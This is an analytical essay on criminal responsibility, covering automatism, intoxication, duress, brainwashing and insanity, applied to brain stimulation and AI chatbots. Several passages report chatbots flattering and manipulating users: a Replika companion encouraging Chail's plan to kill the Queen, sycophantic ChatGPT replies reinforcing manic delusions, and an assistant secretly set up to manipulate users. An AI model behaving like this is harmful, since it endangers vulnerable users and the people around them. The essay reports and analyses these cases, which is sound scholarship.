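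The Law Commission proposed in 2013 to replace the insanity defence with a verdict of "not criminally responsible by reason of recognised medical condition". The verdict would cover both physical and mental illness, but only if the defendant wholly lacked the relevant capacity. The proposal has not become law. *The defence of insanity*, the Commission's page on its current project, describes the case law on automatism as incoherent and says work will start "as soon as resources allow".

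### Sleepwalking

Whether a sleepwalker is acquitted outright can depend on whether the court attributes the sleepwalking to a disease of the mind. Kenneth Parks drove several miles to the home of his parents-in-law one night, killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. Five experts testified that he had been asleep throughout, and the jury acquitted him. In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether he should instead have received the verdict reserved for people with a disease of the mind. On the evidence in his case, the court decided that he should not and upheld his acquittal.

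An English court reached the opposite result for a man who attacked a sleeping neighbour with a bottle and then a video recorder, and who also said he had been sleepwalking. LawTeacher's *Insanity cases*, a set of notes for students, records that the judges considered the cause internal, and he was found not guilty only by reason of insanity. But when Brian Thomas killed his wife in his sleep, English prosecutors eventually dropped their request for an insanity verdict because they saw no purpose in sending him to a psychiatric hospital, and he went free.

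Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the Parks judgments had not made the line between a simple acquittal and a verdict of mental disorder any clearer. In R v Stone (1999), Canada's Supreme Court made a simple acquittal much harder to obtain. Judges now start by assuming that a disease of the mind caused the automatism, and they may consider how likely the trigger is to recur. Brudner imagines a healthy footballer who hurts someone while unconscious from a blow during a match. Because such blows are common in football, the player might have to choose between retiring and a verdict of mental disorder.

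The Parks case is also hard to reconcile with the demand for a total loss of control. Parks started a car and got through seven sets of traffic lights, which required more control than the confused diabetic driver showed in his five miles. The likely explanation is that Denning's definition has two branches. Courts accept that a sleepwalker's mind is absent even when his body performs complicated tasks, but they look for any sign of skill when a driver is awake.

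### Prior fault

A person may also lose the defence through prior fault, meaning earlier blameworthy conduct that caused the loss of control. A driver who falls asleep does not control the car when it crashes, but he was awake when he began to feel drowsy and could have pulled over. Courts have reasoned similarly about a man who drove in his sleep after drinking, because he knew that alcohol had made him sleepwalk before. Another driver lost control of his car when his blood sugar fell, and his defence failed because low blood sugar had caused an accident three months earlier.

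In all these cases, the court places the fault at a time when the defendant still had control. This becomes harder to justify when the earlier conduct was much less serious than the harm. In January 2018, Matthew Brown drank alcohol and took "magic mushrooms" at a party in Calgary. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2022), he lost touch with reality, broke into a nearby house and attacked a woman, who suffered permanent injuries. The trial judge found that his delirium was akin to automatism and acquitted him.

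Parliament added section 33.1 to Canada's Criminal Code in 1995 to prevent such acquittals. As Fischer (2022) explains in *Innocent if Intoxicated?*, the section barred people who had intoxicated themselves from using extreme intoxication as a defence to certain violent offences. The Alberta Court of Appeal relied on it to convict Brown. In May 2022 the Supreme Court unanimously struck the section down and restored his acquittal, because the section allowed a conviction without proof that the accused had intended the act or even performed it voluntarily. Choosing to take a drug is not the same as choosing to attack someone, and many people who take one have no reason to expect violence.

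The judges suggested that Parliament could legislate again, and it did so within six weeks. Under the new section 33.1, which the Parliament of Canada (2022) enacted in June, a person in extreme intoxication can still be guilty of a violent offence if he "departed markedly from the standard of care expected of a reasonable person" in taking the substance. Prosecutors now have to show real carelessness about a foreseeable loss of control, but a person who was that careless is guilty of the assault itself, not of a lesser offence of reckless drug-taking.

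### A jerk and an urge

A patient with a brain stimulator would have the strongest automatism defence if the device simply moved his body. Suppose it sends too strong a pulse, and his arm jerks and knocks a pan of boiling water over a child. He is awake, but his mind did not control the movement, so it falls under Denning's first branch and probably under the American entry for convulsions too. He did not need to lose control of his whole body, because the arm movement is the only act a prosecutor could charge him with.

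The court would then look at the cause. In Quick's case, the judges treated his insulin as the cause, even though a doctor had prescribed it for an illness. The electrical pulses are also a treatment for an illness, so they should count as external. The patient could still lose because of prior fault if his arm had jerked several times that week and he had kept carrying boiling water past children. Agreeing to the operation would not by itself count as prior fault, because no reasonable person regards accepting treatment for Parkinson's disease as careless.

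Suppose that stimulation gives the patient an urge to steal, and he slips a watch into his pocket when the shop assistant turns away. The plea fails because he chose when to take the watch and moved his own hand. He might persuade everyone that he would never have done it without the electrodes, but Denning's exclusion of irresistible impulses and the ruling on disinhibition would both count against him.

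Claydon discusses a similar case from the United States. A man began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, though he had no history of such behaviour. Doctors found a tumour pressing on the front of his brain. The behaviour stopped when surgeons removed the tumour, and his interest in pornography came back when it regrew. This is unusually good evidence of a physical cause, but Claydon concludes that the man would have had no defence in England. He knew that what he did was wrong, and he went to great lengths to hide it.

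Under the Law Commission's proposals, such a man could argue that a medical condition had left him wholly unable to control his physical acts. Claydon doubts that his loss of control was total, but expects that treatments such as DBS may lead to more arguments of this kind. The hypersexual patient whom Doshi and Bhargava described may have a good moral excuse if his urges were nearly impossible to resist, but for now a plea of automatism would fail because his loss of control was not total.

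### A device that changes its own settings

A patient with closed-loop DBS is not less responsible because an algorithm decided how much current to deliver, since the court has to decide what the patient did. If the new setting makes his arm jerk or knocks him unconscious, he has the same defence as he would if a nurse had chosen it. If it makes him reckless and he drives at twice the speed limit, he has no more defence than the man who stole the watch.

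The automatic adjustment matters more to prior fault. A patient on constant stimulation may have learned what his settings do to him, but a device that adapts by itself may do something neither he nor its makers could have predicted. If it gave no warning, it is hard to see what he did wrong. But some implants warn their users instead of acting for them. An epileptic woman who ignores a seizure forecast and drives is much like the drowsy driver who doesn't pull over.

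The device might also wrongly turn itself down. Suppose a driver's Parkinson's symptoms return at once and he can't lift his foot to brake. He lacks physical control, but the cause now looks internal, as it was when Hennessy went without insulin. Yet it would be strange to call him insane when he is thinking clearly, so the English categories fit this case badly. In Canada, a patient whom the device knocks unconscious could have the footballer's problem, because the stimulator is still in his head and may well do the same thing again.

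Closed-loop devices could cause a different problem if courts used them on offenders. A man convicted of a sexual offence might accept an implant that detects arousal and suppresses it. If the detector failed after four years and he offended again, he could not plead automatism, because the failure would have returned him to the degree of control he had before, which was enough to convict him the first time. He could fairly say that he had come to rely on the implant and had no chance to prepare for its failure. That might reduce his blame, but it would not show that he did not act.

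A device that records its own adjustments could make these cases easier to prove. Denning wanted evidence of a blow before a jury heard about concussion, and a log showing a surge of current one second before the accident would be similar evidence. The log would not prove that the patient lost control, but it would give the medical experts a recorded surge to explain.

### Following an assistant's instruction

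Suppose an English landlord asks an AI assistant what to do about a tenant who has stopped paying rent. It tells him to change the locks while she is out. He buys a new lock, waits until she leaves for work and fits it, which is a crime.

Automatism fails here because he acted voluntarily, even though he would never have thought of changing the locks himself. He was conscious, his mind controlled his hands, and he could have stopped at any point before he finished. Since he did not lose control, the court does not have to ask whether the cause was external or whether he was at fault for trusting the assistant.

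He might do better to argue about what he knew. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake can be a defence if it means the person lacked the knowledge or intention that the offence requires. If the assistant had misread the tenant's emails and told him that she had moved out, he could say he did not know he was evicting anyone. But not knowing the law is usually no defence. The code makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law, such as a court judgment, that turns out to be wrong, but a chatbot's answer is not official.

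Some users approve whatever an assistant suggests, almost without reading it. A person who has sent a hundred AI drafts may send the next one, which is defamatory, while thinking about something else. This resembles driving without awareness, and the lorry driver's defence failed because he could still steer. The American code is even clearer because it treats habitual movements as voluntary.

An agent that acts by itself raises a slightly different problem. When OpenClaw created a dating profile for Jack Luo, there was no bodily movement of his at that moment to classify as voluntary or involuntary. But he had typed the instruction that started the process. If such an agent did something that would be a crime for a person, its user's conduct would still include a voluntary act, and the argument would be about whether the user foresaw the result and whether he caused it.

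### Hypnosis as an analogy

The landlord's strongest legal argument would be to compare himself to someone under hypnosis, because a hypnotist also works through words and the subject may then do something complicated. The *Model Penal Code* defines "conduct" as an action together with its accompanying state of mind, and it uses that word for hypnosis, whereas its entry for sleep mentions only bodily movement. The exclusion for hypnosis therefore seems meant to cover even acts that the hypnotised person performs on purpose. It also does not require the hypnotist to be human, so it could apply if an assistant really did hypnotise a user and suggest a theft.

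But ordinary advice is very different from hypnosis. The last entry on the list covers any movement that "otherwise" is not a product of the person's effort or determination, and the word "otherwise" implies that the drafters thought the same of a hypnotised person's conduct. The landlord's conduct was a product of his determination, because he had a problem, asked for help, thought the answer sounded sensible and carried it out. The participants in the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues typically followed the advice only in part, which is not how people in a trance behave.

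A better candidate for the defence is someone who has talked to an assistant for months, treats it as an authority and obeys it without question. Her dependence may be good reason to worry about her autonomy. But if dependence alone made her acts involuntary, the acts of people devoted to a guru or a domineering husband would be involuntary too, and criminal courts do not generally treat them that way. Psychologists also disagree about how much control people lose under hypnosis, so the hypnosis exclusion is a weak basis for extending the defence to milder forms of influence.

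The landlord would have an even weaker case in English law. The Court of Appeal has included "hypnotic influences" in a list of external factors, along with violence, drugs and alcohol. But the list only determines whether the cause of a malfunction is external, and he would still have to point to evidence that he had lost all control. English judges have accepted that a purely psychological event can be an external cause. One allowed a jury to consider automatism when a woman took part in a robbery three days after being raped. The prosecution argued that she must have had at least some control, because she had opened the blade of a penknife, and the jury convicted her. Canadian and English courts have refused to treat life's ordinary stresses and disappointments as external causes, and an encouraging conversation about a tenant is surely milder.

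### The feeling of having acted

People sometimes say "it wasn't me" sincerely, as some users of Anthropic's assistant did after sending messages it had written. Scientists who study the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions, may be able to explain why. Claydon describes work by Haggard and Chambon, who link this feeling to mental processes that precede a voluntary action but accept that it sometimes depends solely on information that reaches the brain afterwards. So a person could act deliberately and then feel, after seeing an unexpected result, that he had not been in control.

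This could help a court understand testimony. A defendant who says he did not feel in charge of his actions may be sincere even if his condition was not automatism. People are also poor witnesses to their own control in ordinary life, because they are not aware of each movement in an action such as changing gear. Claydon quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that people who claim to observe their own minds are really theorising, and that they are "remarkably gullible theorisers".

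But the feeling is poor proof of control. Drivers who had no sense that they were driving have lost their cases because they were still steering. The landlord might feel that the assistant had changed the locks, even though he changed them with his own hands. A person may also feel responsible for an accident that a reflex caused.

Brain scans have not solved the problem. When Claydon wrote in 2015, imaging studies had found no clear sign in the brain that a person was in control. They had routinely found activity in the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, when an action had an outcome the person did not predict. This activity would not separate the innocent from the guilty, because many deliberate acts also have unexpected outcomes. A man who throws a stone at a fence and hits a window did not expect to hit the window, but he threw the stone deliberately. A scan before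 trial would also show the defendant's brain months after the event, but the jury needs to know whether he controlled his body at the time.

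## Does the law excuse a person whose intention was induced from outside?

A person can be in full control of her body and still act on an intention she would never have formed without someone else's interference. The defence of automatism does not help her, because she acted voluntarily. She needs to argue that the intention should not count against her. English judges considered an extreme version of that argument in the case of Barry Kingston.

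### A drugged intention

In March 1992 a jury at Lewes Crown Court convicted Kingston of indecently assaulting a 15-year-old boy. His co-defendant, K.P., admitted assaulting the boy, and the jury found that K.P. had drugged the boy. Kingston said that K.P. had secretly drugged him too, so as to photograph him with the boy and blackmail him, and that he would not have assaulted the boy if he had not been drugged. The trial judge told the jury to acquit Kingston if a drug might have stopped him from forming the intention to commit the assault, but to find him guilty if he did form it, because "a drugged intent is still an intent". So the jury could have convicted him without deciding whether anyone had drugged him.

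The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that the law should excuse someone who loses self-control and forms an intention only because another person secretly drugged him, since the fault is not his. In July 1994 the House of Lords unanimously disagreed. *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997), a decision of the European Commission of Human Rights, recounts that Lord Mustill found no such defence in the general principles of the law or in earlier cases. The "guilty mind" that prosecutors must prove is the state of mind named in the definition of the offence, and it need not be morally blameworthy. The judges also declined to create a new defence, and thought that any such defence should come from Parliament. However, Mustill accepted that moral judgements could affect the punishment.

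The Crown Prosecution Service now applies this ruling to spiked drinks. A person whose drink removed her inhibitions is still guilty if she formed the required intention, even though she would not have acted that way when sober.

Many people will find the Court of Appeal's view fairer. It fits the common reluctance to blame Mele's brainwashed woman, who also acts on an intention that somebody else produced. The best argument for the stricter rule is that anyone can claim a drink or a drug made him want something he would normally resist, and prosecutors would struggle to disprove it. That difficulty is a reason to demand good evidence, but it does little to show that a man who really was drugged deserves a conviction.

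The ruling would also count against the hypersexual patient whom Doshi and Bhargava described if he assaulted someone in England, because he would have intended the assault, whatever caused the urge. A user whose assistant talked her into a crime has a weaker claim to be excused than either man, because she could read everything that influenced her.

### Coffee and cough drops

American states often allow a wider defence of involuntary intoxication. Under the Model Penal Code, it can excuse someone who intended the act if the intoxication left her without substantial capacity to appreciate that the act was wrong or to obey the law. States word the defence differently, and some criminal codes don't mention it.

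In Colorado, a middle-aged woman faced several minor charges after agitated, psychotic behavior. She had little psychiatric history. For about four days before her arrest, she had drunk four or five large pots of coffee a day and hardly slept. She needed only brief treatment and stayed well for about two years. Her lawyer pleaded involuntary intoxication on the basis of caffeine-induced psychosis, and the court acquitted her of all charges.

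Her intoxication counted as involuntary, even though nobody had tricked her into drinking the coffee, because a person who drinks coffee has no particular reason to expect psychosis. Colorado's courts had already reasoned this way about Robert Low, who took 120 cough drops within 24 hours on a hunting trip and attacked a friend he believed was the devil. The packet did not warn of such an effect. Low's trial judge acquitted him as temporarily insane, but the state's Supreme Court held that involuntary intoxication was the proper defence, because the cough drops had caused the psychosis and he could not have foreseen it.

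To be excused in Colorado, Kingston would have had to show that the drug took away his capacity to obey the law. A drug that merely made temptation harder to resist might not do that.

A chatbot user can't rely on this defence as it stands, because the usual definitions of intoxication require a substance that enters the body. The reasoning about foreseeability would still apply fairly well, because someone who talks to an assistant all night for a week and becomes psychotic has done something legal and common, with an effect that few people would expect. But even a generous court could extend the defence only to users who had lost the capacity to appreciate wrongdoing or to control themselves, and most people who take bad advice still have both abilities.

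### Why persuasion is not duress

A defendant who pleads duress admits that he meant to commit the crime but says that somebody forced him to choose it. In England, he must have acted because of a threat of death or serious injury to himself or someone close to him. It must also be true that a sober person of reasonable firmness might have given in and that there was no safe way to escape the threat. Even then, he can't use the defence against a charge of murder or attempted murder. The Model Penal Code is a little broader. It covers unlawful force as well as threats of it, if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, and it makes no exception for murder.

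Duress assumes that the defendant's values are intact. A bank clerk who opens the safe for a man holding her son at gunpoint still thinks that stealing is wrong, and we excuse her because she had to choose between the theft and her son's life. A clerk whom an AI assistant has persuaded to steal faces no such choice. She takes the money because she has come to think she should. The more completely the assistant persuades her, the weaker her claim of duress, because she is no longer acting against her will.

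An assistant could in principle threaten its user, but a threat to publish her private messages would not excuse her in either system, because it is not a threat of violence.

### The trial of Patricia Hearst

The central difficulty in the trial of Patricia Hearst was the difference between acting out of fear and acting out of a new conviction. In February 1974 a small armed group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped the 19-year-old newspaper heiress from her flat in Berkeley, California. Her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks, and she later testified that they had raped her and threatened to kill her. In April they released a recording in which she announced that she had joined them. Less than two weeks later, security cameras filmed her carrying a gun while the group robbed a bank in San Francisco.

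At her trial in 1976, Hearst pleaded duress and said she had believed the group would kill her if she disobeyed. Psychiatrists who testified for her also described coercive persuasion, the process by which captors break down a prisoner's beliefs and replace them. They drew on studies of American prisoners of war in Korea. Prosecutors pointed out that, a month after the robbery, she had fired at a sports shop to help two members of the group escape, although she was alone in a van and could have driven away.

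The two parts of her defence conflicted, because if she had been converted, she was not robbing the bank out of terror. They can be reconciled, since fear may have produced the conversion, but the law had a defence only for acting out of fear. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison. President Carter commuted the sentence in 1979, after she had served less than two years, and President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

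In 1978 the law professor Richard Delgado proposed a defence for brainwashed defendants. He accepted that such a defendant knows what she is doing, means to do it and may even be enthusiastic. She may also have no mental illness and be under no threat at the time. But Delgado argued that because her captors instilled the criminal intention in her for their own purposes, the law should ascribe it to them rather than to her.

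Joshua Dressler, another law professor, replied in 1979 that this would push criminal law towards determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything people do. A brainwashed defendant makes a choice and has the state of mind that the offence requires. Criminal courts do not normally ask where a choice came from, and would find it hard to stop if they started. Nobody chooses their parents or the neighbourhood they grow up in, and a young man who learned to admire violence from his brothers could also say that his intentions were not really his.

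Delgado can answer that coercive persuasion is different because captors impose it deliberately, by force, and usually within weeks, all of which a jury can look for. But a captor's deliberateness mainly shows that he is to blame. It doesn't show that the victim was any less able to refuse than someone whose upbringing did the same to her by accident. In 1985 Delgado published an article asking whether severe deprivation in childhood should also be a defence, so Dressler's worry about a slippery slope had some basis.

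Force seems the strongest part of Delgado's case. Hearst could not leave the closet, choose who spoke to her or look for another opinion, so she had no fair chance to resist the process that changed her. A young man in a violent neighbourhood usually had some chances to resist, even if only a few. This difference would justify a narrow defence for captives without excusing everyone whose past shaped their values.

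### Three months of talks and a theft

Suppose Nadia's talks with her assistant had gone differently, and she had come to believe that the council had exploited her for eleven years and owed her the cost of her training. She transfers the money to herself from the payroll account. She knows this is illegal but now thinks it is fair.

Dressler's objection would easily defeat her defence. She chose to steal, and her reasons came from conversations, as many people's reasons do. Her case would also be weak under Delgado's theory, because no one held her captive, she could close the laptop, and she went to work every day with people who might have told her she was wrong. If the intention to steal was not hers, it is also unclear whose it was. Hearst's captors wanted the bank's money, but an assistant that agrees too readily with its user's complaints may not have intended her to steal, and the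 company that built it may not have either.

Delgado's theory fits better if someone gave the assistant a hidden aim, as Sabour and colleagues did in their experiment. A fraudster might set up an assistant to befriend payroll staff and talk them into sending him money. The intention to steal would then have started with him. But Nadia would still have been free to leave the conversation, and she would have no defence if a human fraudster had persuaded her instead.

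Nadia would at least have better evidence than Hearst. The jury in 1976 had to rely on Hearst's own account of the closet and on experts who disagreed. Nadia's lawyer could show the jury every message, including the first one that suggested the council owed her. This would address the worry about false claims, but not Dressler's point that a well-documented influence is still only an influence. The natural place to use the messages would be at sentencing, where Lord Mustill left room for moral judgement. Even there, they could count against her if they showed that she brought up the theft first and kept asking until the assistant agreed.

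### When the belief is a delusion

Nadia's position changes if the talks leave her deluded rather than just persuaded. In English law a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind left him unable to know what he was doing or that it was wrong. This test, which comes from the M'Naghten case of 1843, doesn't cover a person who knows that an act is wrong but can't stop himself.

Severe psychosis is therefore not always enough to establish insanity. Carla Lovejoy was psychotic when she stabbed her younger daughter, and insanity was the main issue at her trial for attempted murder. The jury found her guilty. In the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Carla Lovejoy* (2026), the judge explained that this verdict meant the jury were sure she had known the stabbing was wrong.

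The M'Naghten judges also thought that if a person is deluded about one thing but otherwise sane, a court should judge him as if the delusion were true. If he kills a man he wrongly believes is trying to kill him, he should go free, because he would have been defending himself. If he kills a man he wrongly believes has ruined his reputation, he is guilty, because killing for revenge would be a crime even if the belief were true. On this approach, a user who comes to believe that his neighbour is about to stab him has a possible defence, but one who comes to believe that he has a mission to punish the rich does not.

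Diminished responsibility is more flexible, but in England it applies only to murder, which it reduces to manslaughter. The defendant must have had an abnormality of mental functioning, caused by a recognised medical condition, that helps to explain the killing. The abnormality must also have substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, judge rationally or control himself. In *R v Gogoa Tape* (Newbery, 2025), the defendant, who strangled his partner, had undiagnosed schizophrenia and believed that he was being persecuted. The judge recorded that these delusions had substantially impaired his judgement and self-control.

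An outside contribution does not rule out this defence. James Madden had used cannabis before he killed, and one psychiatrist called the drug the "wind" that fanned the flames of his psychosis. But the psychosis lasted for months after he stopped using cannabis, so the doctors diagnosed an enduring disorder. The judge in *R v James Madden* (2026) thought prosecutors could hardly have refused Madden's plea to manslaughter. A court might likewise treat a chatbot as something that made an underlying illness worse.

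### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

*R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), the trial judge's sentencing remarks in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, is the fullest judicial account of a crime in which a chatbot encouraged the offender. On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Chail, who was 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and a metal mask. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. The remarks describe his conversations with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika.

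The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea, because he didn't join Replika until 2 December, just over three weeks before the offence. By his own account he had conceived the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. In September he was searching for information about the royal family's Christmas, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November.

The chatbot, Sarai, did encourage Chail. After he told it that he was an assassin, he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die but agreed that they would be united in death. Chail told a doctor that being with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

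The chatbot also gave Chail a reason to stop. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised that he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. The judge accepted that this was why he gave up the plan.

The three psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's illness more than about the chatbot. Dr Brown, who was treating him, found autism, depression and a first episode of psychosis, and thought his loneliness had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Dr Hafferty, who had treated him earlier, thought psychosis and depression had critically impaired his judgement and self-control. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, found neither autism nor psychosis. He thought Chail was a lonely and angry young man who knew he was talking to a machine and had once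 asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. Blackwood thought the chatbot's support might have reinforced Chail's intentions, but he did not think anything in the case reduced Chail's responsibility.

Mr Justice Hilliard agreed with Brown and Hafferty that Chail had autism and was psychotic by Christmas. He treated Chail's belief that he was talking to an angel through the app as a delusion. But he found that Chail had decided to kill the Queen before he became ill, so the idea "was not itself a product of mental illness" and his responsibility was still significant. He therefore rejected a purely medical order and imposed a prison sentence that would begin in hospital.

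| Offence | Sentence before allowing for mental disorder | After allowing for it | After the guilty plea | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign | 80 months | 66 months | 44 months | 44 months |
| Offensive weapon | 42 months | 35 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| Threats to kill | 96 months | 80 months | 53 months | 48 months |

The judge first made a small allowance for Chail's age, remorse and clean record, then took about a sixth off each sentence for mental disorder. The last column also reflects a reduction to keep the total proportionate. That total is nine years, with a further five on licence. The judge listed no reduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

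The chatbot did help Chail indirectly, as a symptom of his illness rather than as an accomplice. Three things persuaded the judge that he was psychotic: his belief that he could reach Sarai through the app, his sense of purpose, and his belief that he was becoming a Sith Lord from *Star Wars*. If he had been sane and merely flattered, the same messages might not have helped him at all.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

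A court in Maine went further in October 2025, when a judge ruled that Samuel Whittemore was not criminally responsible for killing his wife with a fire poker and badly injuring his mother that February. The judge committed him to the state's custody for psychiatric care. According to the Bangor Daily News (2025), a state psychologist testified that he had bipolar disorder and was manic and deluded during the attack. She said he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, and that this and work stress had together made him unstable. A psychologist for the defence said Whittemore believed that robots were taking over and that his wife had become part machine.

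The court found Whittemore not criminally responsible. An expert thought ChatGPT had played a role, but the reported ruling does not adopt that opinion. Whittemore could have received the same verdict if he had developed the same delusions from films about robots.

In another case, the prosecution relied on the defendant's chatbot logs. Federal prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting the fire that later became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They showed the jury his requests to ChatGPT for images of a burning city and his question about whether he could be held responsible for a fire caused by a cigarette. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had objected that some of the scenes he wanted were too violent, and that he had cursed at it. The trial ended in a mistrial after the jury split 10–2 in his favour,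 according to TechSpot (2026). We can't infer from the split how the jurors interpreted the logs.

Other accounts are still allegations. Florida's attorney general said that ChatGPT gave significant advice to Phoenix Ikner, whom prosecutors accuse of a mass shooting at Florida State University. Ikner was awaiting trial when Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) appeared in April. In Connecticut, Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, so no criminal court will try him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report that a civil suit claims ChatGPT turned him against her.

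### Do chatbots start delusions or worsen them?

Doctors have begun to describe patients who developed delusions while using a chatbot heavily. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026), one of the clearest reports, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT for his master's thesis and moved on to personal problems. Within eight weeks he was severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time.

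This is good evidence that such an illness can begin during heavy chatbot use in someone with no known risk, but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused it. Mania often first appears in young adults, and early mania might itself make a person talk to a chatbot all day.

In other cases, possible causes besides the chatbot are more obvious. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could speak to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot first warned her that it could not replace him, but later told her that she was "at the edge of something". She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep. She recovered after treatment but relapsed three months later, after returning to the chatbot. The relapse would be stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed if she had not also stopped her antipsychotic,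 restarted the stimulant and lost sleep again. By then she was using a newer model, which she found much harder to manipulate.

In two reports, the patients had taken drugs that could explain their psychosis. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they did not consider the chatbot the main cause. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a man who used cannabis and steroids and slept very little because he worked long hours with AI. Lost sleep may be an important route to illness that does not depend on what the chatbot said.

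The best count of psychosis linked to chatbot use comes from one large American medical centre. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently got worse through chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It had apparently set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

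Yet 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. These figures are compatible, because people often have odd ideas and suspicions for some time before they first see a doctor. A chatbot that agrees with someone at that stage might turn a passing suspicion into a fixed belief, worsening an illness that nobody had yet noticed.

The true number of cases is probably higher, since doctors had no routine reason to ask about chatbots or write down the answers. The raters also had to judge the chatbot's role from clinical notes, without seeing the conversations. Most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, but chatbot use was also growing quickly then.

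Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined the conversations directly in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and whose logs showed signs of delusion. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The logs show how a chatbot can reinforce a delusion. But because the study included only people who reported harm, with no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, it can't show how often this happens or whether these people would have become ill without the chatbot.

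The evidence that chatbots worsen symptoms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they start them, but neither has been proven. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, also concludes that the existing reports cannot establish cause. A better study would follow heavy users from before they had symptoms, with access to their conversations and records of their sleep and drug use.

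In an English court, it may matter less than it seems whether an AI assistant started a user's mania or worsened it. Mania is an illness whatever set it off, so a manic defendant could plead insanity or diminished responsibility on the usual terms. The court would mainly consider what he understood and how impaired he was at the time. A user who had no illness but had become very sure of something false would have to rely on the ordinary rules about mistakes.

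The cause would matter more if an American court extended Colorado's reasoning to chatbots, because the defendant would have to show that he could not have foreseen the effect. The woman who believed she was speaking to her brother could hardly have foreseen her first psychotic episode. If she had committed a crime during her relapse, prosecutors could have argued that she knew what sleepless nights with a chatbot had done to her. She could have replied that her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and put her back on the stimulant.

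## Does it matter whether influence comes through an electrode or through words?

Criminal courts rarely ask where a defendant's intention came from, but philosophers can stipulate its origin and then ask whether the person who acted on it is to blame. Most of their examples involve neuroscientists and electrodes rather than conversations. Before applying their conclusions to AI assistants, we need to know whether it matters that an electrode acts on brain tissue while an assistant produces words that someone has to read.

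### Blame for what a stimulated patient does

Klaming and Haselager argued that deep brain stimulation may change some patients so much that they no longer experience themselves as the same person. If such a patient then causes damage, the break in psychological continuity puts his legal responsibility in question. Roskies (2015) retells one of their examples in *Agency and intervention*. After a man had been treated for severe tics for a long time, his doctors increased the strength of his stimulation. He crouched in a corner, spoke in a childish voice and kicked at anyone who came near, because he was afraid of being thrown into the basement. He recovered when they turned the current down, but could not recall exactly what had happened.

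If he had hurt a nurse, hardly anyone would have blamed him. Klaming and Haselager describe him as having entered a different identity. Roskies thinks we can equally say that the current gave him irrational beliefs, since he thought he was a child in danger and no evidence could change his mind. Her explanation is more useful because it doesn't depend on a break in continuity. The hypersexual patient has a plausible excuse even though he knew who he was. A man whose outlook changes completely after a religious conversion is still to blame if he starts hitting people.

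Roskies treats full agency as a collection of abilities and proposes eight questions to find out which of them a person has lost. The first five are whether he forms an intention at all, whether it arose in the normal way or brain stimulation simply caused it, whether he acts for reasons, whether he formed the beliefs he acts on rationally, and whether he endorses the desires he acts on. The other three are whether he can still assess his intentions, whether he can still hold himself back, and whether he experiences the act as voluntary.

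Beeker and colleagues describe a 64-year-old Parkinson's patient who seems to have lost some of these abilities and kept others. On the second day after his operation, he attacked hospital staff and his own family, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation. He evidently formed intentions, since trying to steal things is not a reflex, but he could not restrain himself.

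Brain interventions can also restore agency. Roskies imagines a man, Harry, whose decisions no longer reach his muscles because of a damaged connection. A neuroscientist detects each decision and sends a pulse to the other side of the damage. Harry's movements now depend on someone interfering with his brain, yet he is as responsible for them as he ever was. Roskies concludes that we should judge an intervention by how it affects a person's abilities.

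### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of the control that blame requires. In their account, the process in a person that produced an act must respond to reasons and be the person's own.

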